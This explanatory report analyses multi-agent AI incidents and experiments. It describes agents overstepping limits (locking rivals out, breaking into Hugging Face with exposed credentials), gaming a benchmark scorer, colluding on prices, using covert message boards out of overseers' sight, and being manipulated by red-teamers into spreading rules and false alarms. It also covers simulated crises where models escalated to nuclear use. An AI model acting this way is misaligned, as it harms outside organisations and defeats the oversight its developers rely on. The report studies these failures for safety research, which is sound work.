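Few of the intrusions of 2025 and 2026 involved one AI agent reacting to another, and investigators had only part of the record. In a laboratory, researchers can run several agents together and keep every message, as they did in two studies from 2026. In one, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead a small group of agents. In the other, which involved no attacker, Anthropic gave copies of its own models conflicting tasks.

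### Six agents and twenty researchers

For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested six agents in February 2026. All six ran on OpenClaw, the software that the altered release of Cline installed on users' machines. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, lasting memory and a place in a Discord chat group. It could run commands on its machine and rewrite its own standing instructions. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also send it requests. OpenClaw's developers advise against exposing agents to strangers in this way, so these six were probably easier targets than carefully installed agents.

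Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) shared one chat group and ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira were in a separate group and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. People started most of the agents' actions, because the agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them act unprompted.

In the clearest case of planted material spreading, an outsider persuaded Ash to adopt rules for the chat group that the outsider could still edit. When reminded of the edited rules, Ash refused to follow them about half the time. The outsider reworded them after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It removed people from the chat group and sent Flux manipulative emails to try to make it shut down. Ash also shared the rules with Jarvis and explained them, without any instruction to do so from the outsider or in the rules.

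Unlike the self-copying instructions described earlier, these rules contained no request for agents to reproduce them, so a filter that looks for such requests would have missed them. Ash passed them on anyway while talking to another agent. But Shapira and colleagues do not report that Jarvis followed the rules or that Flux shut down. The case shows a path between agents, which is only half of what Wu and colleagues require as proof of spread.

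In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, made up an emergency that defamed a named person, and told Ash to warn everyone it could. Ash emailed its whole contact list and others. It also tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but its account happened to be suspended. Within minutes, several people had asked the researcher about the message. The false alarm came from a sender people knew, as it did when the AP's account was hacked in 2013. There is no report of another agent acting on Ash's warning.

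Ash and Flux did change each other's behaviour when an outsider asked each to reply whenever the other posted. They exchanged messages for about an hour and designed a procedure for working together, then shut down the scheduled tasks that kept the exchange going. The researchers had planned this test after an incident in which the two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation and their alarmed owner took Flux offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Anyone who saw only the agents' messages could have mistaken that episode for a self-sustaining cascade.

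The longest chain reached an agent outside the laboratory. A researcher told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher had twice approved a drastic alternative, it wiped its own email set-up. The message remained on the provider's server. The next day, at its owner's request, Ash described the episode on Moltbook. An unknown party's agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials.

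Nobody in the study had wanted that accusation. The episode is a small version of the cascades this report covers, with an initiator, two agents and an unexpected result. But people approved or requested the steps in the middle, and the accusation had no reported consequences.

### When the agents warned each other or refused

The channels that carried the planted rules could also carry warnings. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner later reminded both agents to deal with their email, each posted a summary of its recent work. Doug read Mira's summary and warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same approach on both of them. Mira replied that it would stop complying with such requests. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

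Doug and Mira also rejected an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Their conclusion was correct, but they reached it by messaging the owner's Discord account, which the impostor would have controlled if the email had been true. Each agent then treated the other's agreement as further support, though it added almost none because both ran on the same model and relied on the same account.

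In another test, an agent refused to publish a message designed to spread among other agents. It decoded the hidden part of the message and identified it as an attempt to extract data. The refusal stopped the chain at its first step, where it is easiest to stop.

All sixteen cases in the study are isolated demonstrations, and none provides a measured rate. Eleven are the main cases, and the other five did not go as the researchers had planned. Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, which takes only one example of each. Their figure of "roughly half" for Ash's refusals comes closest to a rate, but the outsider kept changing the wording. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, but the team did not record every failed attempt, so readers cannot calculate how often such an attack succeeds.

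### Three agents with incompatible orders

The conflict experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) had no attacker and many more repetitions, with 120 four-hour runs for each model. In each run, Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

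The agents soon noticed that something was undoing their work. With every model tested, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to protect their own versions and sabotage the rest. They repeatedly shut down each other's programs and blocked each other's accounts, and some disguised their programs as another agent's. Each act of self-defence gave the other two agents more evidence that they were under attack.

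Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by outcome. A run ended by *force* when one agent locked the others out of the server, and by *passivity* when all but one gave up. It ended in a *truce* when all three agreed on how to stop. The remaining runs had not settled when time ran out. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

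In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others were also following orders. They apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs and asked for a human to decide. But in some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 that ended in a truce, one agent first locked the others out and only later restored their access. If the server had been running a hospital's appointments, the lockout could have done damage before the truce was reached.

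Some groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest that nobody had told them to hold. They measured how well each version performed and kept the winner. In one run, the agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the task their users had set, under a deal those users knew nothing about.

This is good evidence of escalation between AI agents, since they responded to each other and their sabotage became more aggressive. But Anthropic does not report runs where a program that never retaliates replaced one of the agents, so some of the sabotage may be how each agent treats any obstacle.

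### Copies that make the same choice

The three agents in each conflict had different orders. Copies of one model with the same orders and similar information tend to do the same thing, even when there are thousands of options. Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a game-building project, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program, then ran into similar failures.

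Suppose each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake, so that three make it on average. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that more than half make it together is about one in 270 million. If the agents are perfect copies in the same situation, the average is still three, but all 30 make the mistake 10% of the time and none make it the other 90%. A service that can easily handle three failures may stop working when all 30 agents fail at once.

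The same reasoning changes the forecast for spread. In the earlier invented example, each affected agent exposes two others that can write onward, and 40% of agents obey. If each agent responds independently, R is 0.8 and every chain dies out. But if all the agents are copies, and 40% of attack messages work on every copy while the rest work on none, the average is unchanged and a message that works has an R of 2. About 80% of the chains started by such messages will keep growing, which is 32% of all attempts. A firm that knew only the 40% average could not tell which situation it was in.

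In Anthropic's job-queue test, identical agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Frequent requests can help a single agent, but they stop helping when every agent makes them. Identical agents were enough to cause this overload, whereas the 2010 crash involved several kinds of trader.

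Similarity between agents can also reduce competition. Anthropic set up markets in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and told each agent to maximise its own profit. In the textbook Bertrand model of such a market, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so rivals undercut each other until the price falls to cost. Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

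Anthropic calls both results collusion. The evidence is strong where the agents agreed on prices in writing. Without the private channel, matching prices could mean that the agents were cooperating through the public list, but identical sellers with identical costs may also arrive at the same price separately. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by hiding the list to see whether prices drift apart, or by forcing one seller's price down to see whether the others punish it. The difference may matter little to customers, who overpay either way if the price stays above the competitive level. It matters for prevention because monitoring the agents' messages would not stop sellers that can collude without writing to each other.

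Anthropic expects agents in the wider world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on models from different companies. It also suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules for scarce resources. Such a forum might have helped with the job queue, but the sellers in the pricing game used a similar one to fix prices.

### When one source lies

The closest Anthropic came to testing a malicious insider was an experiment with one dishonest source. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it could not see. It relied on reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decisions. The reports partly overlapped, so a careful reader could identify the liar by comparing reports. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

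Mythos 5 chose the right route about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better across several kinds of decision. But this liar was easier to catch than a real one would be, because it followed a script and lied at a constant rate. A human insider could report honestly for weeks and then lie once, about the decision that mattered most. The test also guaranteed that honest sources would eventually contradict the false reports, whereas the haulier's agent in the invented insulin case had only the wholesaler's word to go on.

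Teaching agents to be more suspicious would create a different problem. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with only 17–36% for other models. If four agents voted by coin toss, a majority would choose the better option 31% of the time.

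To do well in this second test, the group has to believe one member whose evidence contradicts what everyone else thinks. An agent that doubts all unusual reports would resist the liar but ignore the honest dissenter. People manage this tension partly through institutions such as courts, reputations and peer review, as Anthropic points out, but an agent that joins a market for one afternoon has no reputation to lose.

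### Why more capable models did not always cooperate better

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game together in 12 hours. The games were poor with every model, but how the agents worked differed a lot between models. The table shows these results alongside those from Anthropic's other model comparisons.

| Test | Older or less capable models | Newer or more capable models |
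|---|---|---|
| Conflicting orders | Most Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 runs ended by force or never settled | 98% of Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce, some after a lockout |
| One lying source | Sonnet models fell to 62% accuracy | Mythos 5 stayed near 85% |
| Facts split among a group | Models other than Mythos 5 chose well in 17–36% of runs | Mythos 5 chose well in about 85% |
| Building a game together | Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes but combined few of them | Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most changes but rarely shared files; Sonnet 5 did both |

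In the game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided clashing changes largely by keeping to their own files. That is a sensible way to finish a task, but it gives agents little practice at handling disagreements when they have to share something, as they had to in the conflict experiment.

Skill at completing tasks can also make a conflict worse, because a more capable agent is better at removing obstacles, and another agent may be the obstacle. Anthropic found that Mythos-class agents often succeeded in locking others out before they made peace. Anthropic suggests that cooperation also depends on considering what other agents are trying to do and knowing when to stop and ask a person. Training that rewards an agent for finishing its own task would not necessarily improve either ability.

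Anthropic concludes that coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence. Its results only partly support this, since Mythos 5 did far better than older models in three of the four tests. Greater capability may have helped, or Anthropic may have trained that model differently, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The safer conclusion is that high scores on other tasks do not guarantee good cooperation, so developers have to test for it.

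When agents do cooperate well, they can find things that separate agents miss. In another test, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 using about a quarter of the computing effort. About half of the group's finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and without those finds the two methods were about equally efficient. But the two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so most of the group's finds were new. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise. This was defensive work, but a criminal who ran such a group would benefit in the same way.

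### What a malicious initiator could change

The conflict experiment is limited evidence about misuse. No bad actor started the conflict, all of the models came from one developer, and the three agents in each run were copies of the same model. The agents also had enough control over the shared server to lock each other out, which a careful firm might not allow.

The result is more worrying in one respect because there was no attacker. The agents fought after receiving ordinary requests that happened to conflict, so an initiator might only need to create a conflict and let the agents continue it. An attacker could also do things that a confused colleague would not, such as agreeing to a truce and then breaking it, or presenting itself as a neutral judge. The Rust agent's choice of measures shows that an agent can use a peace process to its own advantage.

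The 98% truce rate may also fall when different models meet, because every agent has to agree. If each agent decides independently, three agents that each agree 99.3% of the time will all agree about 98% of the time. Replacing one of them with an agent that agrees only 20% of the time lowers the rate to about 20%. Real agents influence each other, so the true figure could be higher or lower, and tests on copies alone do not measure it.

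Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (April 2026) comes closer to a test with a real attacker. The researchers attacked a live internal platform on which more than 100 agents represented different people. The agents used several of OpenAI's GPT models and already had reputations and weeks of past conversations.

In one test, a message asked an agent to reveal private data and pass the request on. All six agents in the test group received it and complied. The message then circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. Each agent forwarded the message to only one other, so R could not exceed 1 and the test could not show growth. Six agents is also a small sample. If each had independently had a 61% chance of obeying, all six would still have obeyed about 5% of the time. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues,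 2026), a later Microsoft article, says that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but that figure seems to be the size of the platform rather than the number of agents reached.

Another test provides better evidence that agents can add to what an attacker starts. To provoke a pile-on, the researchers caused one agent to post a false accusation against another and encouraged a few more to support it. The post attracted 299 comments from 42 agents, but the accusing agent wrote 108 of them, so the reaction was less widespread than the total suggests. Some agents invented evidence that the researchers had not supplied, and an agent that objected received more negative votes than positive ones.

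The researchers also used three fake accounts that vouched for one another. Many agents treated this agreement as proof and disclosed private information, though some refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Doug and Mira showed the same weakness when they relied on each other's judgement, but here an attacker exploited it.

Resistance spread on the platform too. One agent wrote a widely read post about protecting privacy, and other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before. The shared wording is good evidence that the post influenced them. Microsoft Research did not report running the same attacks with the post removed, so the post's effect on their success rate is unknown.

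Huang and colleagues used AI to generate about 30,000 unusual bargaining tactics from 2,500 Wikipedia articles and tried them on agents in a simple market. In 1,000 negotiations between two copies of GPT-5.1 without these tactics, both sides always gained. With the tactics, some sellers accepted a loss. A study that tests only the tricks people usually think of could therefore overestimate how well agents resist attacks.

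Neither the Microsoft study nor Shapira and colleagues' measures how a human attack spreads through a mixture of models. Microsoft's agents all used one developer's models, and the study describes cases without giving rates. Shapira and colleagues used models from two developers but kept them in separate groups. To measure this spread, researchers could send an agent the same attack from a stranger and from another agent, for every pairing of models, and count how often the recipient obeyed and how many others it then affected. They would repeat the runs without the attacker to see what the agents do anyway, and with a fixed program in place of one agent. They would also compare an attacker who sends one message and leaves with one who watches and adjusts.

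Such an experiment would be large but feasible. Measuring an obedience rate of around 40% to within ten percentage points takes about 92 independent trials. Four models give 16 combinations of sender and recipient, counting each model paired with itself, so this measurement alone would need nearly 1,500 trials. Each trial would need a fresh copy of the network, because agents that read the same posts influence one another and trials inside a single network would not be independent.

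## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: coordination without a malicious start

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it or to cooperate, so the case has no malicious initiator. It is still the largest documented instance of AI agents coordinating against a real organisation, and it gives some idea of what deliberate misuse could start.

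### From the first messages to the August reports

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a given software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but the isolation failed.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, one in OpenAI's own technical report and the other in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

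| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving each other messages on an internal OpenAI service |
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service, and OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the messages |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents set up new message boards |
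| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and posts them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
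| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). These actions averaged about 160 an hour around the clock.

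### How the agents divided the work

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in five days. The board began when an agent with an impossible task asked whether anyone had an idea. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages.

Unlike a chain of emails, the board did not need invitations to grow, because agents usually found it on their own while exploring the same internal service. One post could reach every current reader and every agent that arrived later, including the new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. A reproduction number based on how many others each agent writes to would leave out most of this spread.

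About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget introduced itself. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

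The agents also invented rules for sharing tools. An agent could claim ownership of a file, ask others to hold off or veto a plan. When one owner went quiet, a teammate announced a countdown and took over after hearing no objection. The owner thanked it on returning. Other attempts worked less well. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

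The agents were trying to learn how ExploitGym scored their work, but some experiments needed a group because each agent stopped running once it submitted an answer and could not see what happened next. Agents near the end of their budgets arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. Others ran tests that could ruin their own chance of passing. One hesitated until another agent argued that its score was already lost and that the result could help hundreds. The hesitant agent concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice", but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the test.

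### Why they joined, and which agents objected

The attack began as an attempt to cheat. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and the agents soon looked for a shortcut that would work on all of them. They found one within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint findings. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would inspect their working and reject any answer obtained by a shortcut. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about the scorer.

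OpenAI did not run that check. The agents broke into a company to get around it, when they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. In Anthropic's experiments, copies of one model tended to make the same mistakes. Here, hundreds of agents shared a mistaken belief about the check and used the board to make plans based on it.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. Another agent's assignment was a factor in 25 cases, and a wish to help other agents was a factor in 21. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail.

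The figures complicate the first press accounts. In WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University compared the agents to students who break into a teacher's house to steal the answer key. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues instead think the main aim was to understand the scorer, which better fits the fact that the agents could already produce answers. But many agents had both aims, and some just hoped to find something useful.

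Of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had used the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The investigators found one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using its access to them. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A fourth vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the email was never sent. The veto carries the name of the agent that had found the exposed credentials, so the agent that objected to the email had apparently not objected to the break-in.

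No agent is known to have warned a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some of them thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board. These agents may have been more willing to go along because they were dealing with agents like themselves, whereas the agents that refused hackerbot-claw's attempts to manipulate them were dealing with an outsider. But the two groups also differed in their models, tasks and safeguards.

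### A group, or many copies of one model?

One reading is that hundreds of copies of the same model were pursuing the same test score and behaved alike. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of an investigator's essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence put it more simply, saying that communication and concealment may be useful to a system that tries very hard to finish a task.

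Much of the evidence fits this account. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the board. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents also had the same ideas independently. Some had started another message board about five hours before the main one, and two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. In May, a single agent had already used an exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file.

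Training had encouraged these habits. OpenAI taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, but in rare cases some also learned to use improvised channels, and training then rewarded that behaviour. The research model's training overlapped with the period when the first message board existed, which may help to explain why its agents created another so soon after OpenAI erased the first. OpenAI also found that cheating and probing of off-limits systems increased during training runs that contributed to the model.

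The other reading is that the group did things its members would not have done alone. On 11 July, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them posted a working method. The second inventor's mailbox idea also spread, and at least one agent explicitly copied it from another. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, but they say some of the coordination may have been a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a reliable way to fool the scorer.

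The two readings are compatible. In Yang and colleagues' terms, the willingness to cheat and to use other people's credentials looks *inherited*, because agents showed it individually. The board probably *amplified* it by sharing one agent's discovery with hundreds of agents. The experiments that sent results to the group after an agent had stopped were *composition-induced*, since they would have been pointless without other agents to read the results.

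Most of the tens of thousands of agents in the ExploitGym runs never used the main board, so comparing them with the agents that did could test this. If similar agents that did not use the board rarely tried to break into outside companies, despite equally hard tasks and equally large budgets, the board made a large difference. Wijk and colleagues could not make that comparison because the transcripts OpenAI selected for them covered agents linked to the board or the intrusion. They could not rerun the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

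### How the intrusion ended, and the delay in identifying OpenAI

The attack weakened before anyone is known to have intervened. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but do not know what it was. The remaining agents continued until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion on its own systems without tracing it to a developer.

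OpenAI missed several earlier chances to stop its agents. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of them using the board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, staff investigated an alert and found the board, but decided the test did not need to stop. After the outage of early July, OpenAI removed the weakness it had found and erased the messages. The leaders of incident response did not yet realise how significant the agents' communication was, and agents had a new board within three days of the rebuild.

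On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not yet know that its agents were the attackers. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because agents were breaking further into OpenAI's infrastructure. Staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours later. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them, and that the name of an OpenAI server had appeared in its own investigation.

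Identifying the developer took nine days from the first break-in and seven from the end of the attack. That was quick compared with the five years before the CFTC's complaint against Sarao, but the intrusion lasted less than three days. OpenAI found the connection only because its agents were still active and had set off an internal alarm. If they had stopped on 13 July, the search could have taken longer.

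OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July, stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and shut down a remaining version from the same family on 29 July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and the next one may be different.

### What the investigations left open

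Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The investigators found no larger falsifications but could have missed some.

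OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. The investigation did not cover the further break-in at OpenAI on 19 July or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has offered its own explanation, but the investigation did not independently test it. METR wants outside researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to find out whether agents would do something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

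OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, according to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, its page with updates for July, August and September. It now attributes the attack to models that turned to unacceptable methods when their tasks were hard. OpenAI still ranks this as the most severe incident of its kind that it has found among its models. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed incidents of their own, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

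### If a person had given the first order

Some critics think people bear more of the blame than OpenAI's account suggests. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told WVPE that switching off safeguards was a human decision and that the system followed its instructions. People did create dangerous conditions by switching off safeguards and asking the agents to carry out attacks, but they did not choose Hugging Face as the victim. OpenAI told each agent to use one particular weakness against one test target, and the agents knew that Hugging Face was not one of those targets.

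The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face for information about a test, and their main coordinator seemed to give up when it found nothing relevant. A person who wanted to steal or destroy data would probably have chosen the victim and kept the agents focused on it. That person would also have had more reason to hide than the agents, which often worked around automatic security checks but rarely considered how to avoid being noticed by people.

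Resources would have been a greater obstacle. OpenAI supplied tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days, and an unreleased model with reduced safeguards. Someone using its public products would face stronger restrictions. In a test OpenAI ran after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the software and instructions used in those products. Those instructions would not constrain an attacker with a capable open-weight model. OpenAI forecasts that attackers will deliberately build such groups of agents and considers this a near-term threat, but the July intrusion could not establish that.

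A similar intrusion using an open-weight model would also be harder to stop. OpenAI could stop every agent once it understood what was happening, because it controlled the model and the machines. If an attacker had spread the agents across rented and stolen computers, Hugging Face could still have cut off their access, but the agents could have moved on to another target.

An initiator might not need to own the agents. The board did not verify who was posting until some agents began signing messages on 13 July, and many readers accepted work from names they did not know. An intruder who gained access to such a board could pose as another agent and propose a target. The accidental impersonation shows that a post under the wrong name could trigger a real action. But the agents' shared interest in the test score may have limited how far an outsider could redirect them, and they sometimes obeyed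 a veto. Wijk and colleagues did not test this and could not have, because the research model was locked away.

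## Simulated crises in which AI systems advise rival states

A hostile act by one state could start a cascade if other states' AI systems responded before anyone had reviewed their responses. No public record shows such an exchange. The evidence comes from simulated crises, in which language models play the leaders of rival countries, and from an analogy with the 2010 crash.

### The flash war argument

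Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned of a "flash war", a conflict that automated systems escalate too fast for people to control (CNAS, 2018). He noted that battlefields have nothing like the trading pauses that protect stock markets. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he added that trading programs act within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene.

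The argument rests on three assumptions. Governments have delegated authority to the systems, either by letting them act on their own or by approving whatever they recommend. The systems respond too quickly for anyone to review their decisions. And signalling is poor, so neither side can reliably tell what the other did or intended.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that keeping a human in the loop would be enough to stop escalation. Commanders short of time may defer to the machine, and even a commander who doesn't can stop only one side. Human involvement may only delay escalation unless something halts it on every side, and no one can pause two armies at once the way CME paused trading in the E-mini.

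### How proportionate replies can still climb

Suppose two states' systems are set to answer each attack with one 90% as large, so that the conflict dies down. State A disables 100 of state B's servers. B's system counts 125 because it includes 25 that B's own staff switched off as a precaution, so it disables about 113 of A's servers. A's system then makes the same mistake.

| Move | Servers disabled | Servers the victim counts | Reply, at 90% of the count |
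|---|---|---|---|
| A attacks | 100 | 125 | 113 |
| B replies | 113 | 141 | 127 |
| A replies | 127 | 158 | 142 |
| B replies | 142 | 178 | 160 |

Each move is 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times the one before, so the escalation factor g is above 1 even though both systems are trying to do less damage than they suffered. The twelfth reply disables about 411 servers, and each side's own logs show a restrained response to an increasingly aggressive enemy. With this much overcounting, the exchange shrinks only if replies stay below 80% of the counted damage, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Errors that fall equally in both directions would largely cancel out, so the exchange escalates this way only if the systems consistently overestimate the damage.

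Faster systems send more replies before anyone looks, though speed doesn't change g. If a review takes an hour and the systems reply once a day, the review finishes before the next reply. If they reply once a minute, the sixtieth reply disables more than 1,000 times as many servers as the opening attack did, assuming that many are still running.

### What the simulations found

Rivera and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). This early study is now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much. Payne, of King's College London, points out that studies of this kind usually asked for a single decision or used simplified payoffs. They couldn't show what happens as two sides learn each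 other's habits.

In Payne's own study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of nuclear-armed powers in two-sided games. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models had 30 options, from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. Payne gave the options scores of up to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

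Every game included nuclear threats or posturing by at least one side. The table gives the share of games in which each model went further.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 sides, counting both sides of its game against itself, so one side's result changes a percentage by about seven points. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once, and GPT-5.2 never did. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a stronger one and told only the model that had made the move. This turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, both already severe nuclear escalations, into all-out war.

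No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of moves. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

The models often assessed their opponents accurately. Claude's predictions in the open-ended games were off by an average of 85 points on the 1,000-point scale. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, it usually did more than it had announced. GPT-5.2 identified this pattern and attributed it to poor self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed that it was deliberate.

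The worst misreadings came near deadlines. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and interpreted GPT-5.2's failure to act on an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. In another game, Gemini flagged that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but still predicted a milder move.

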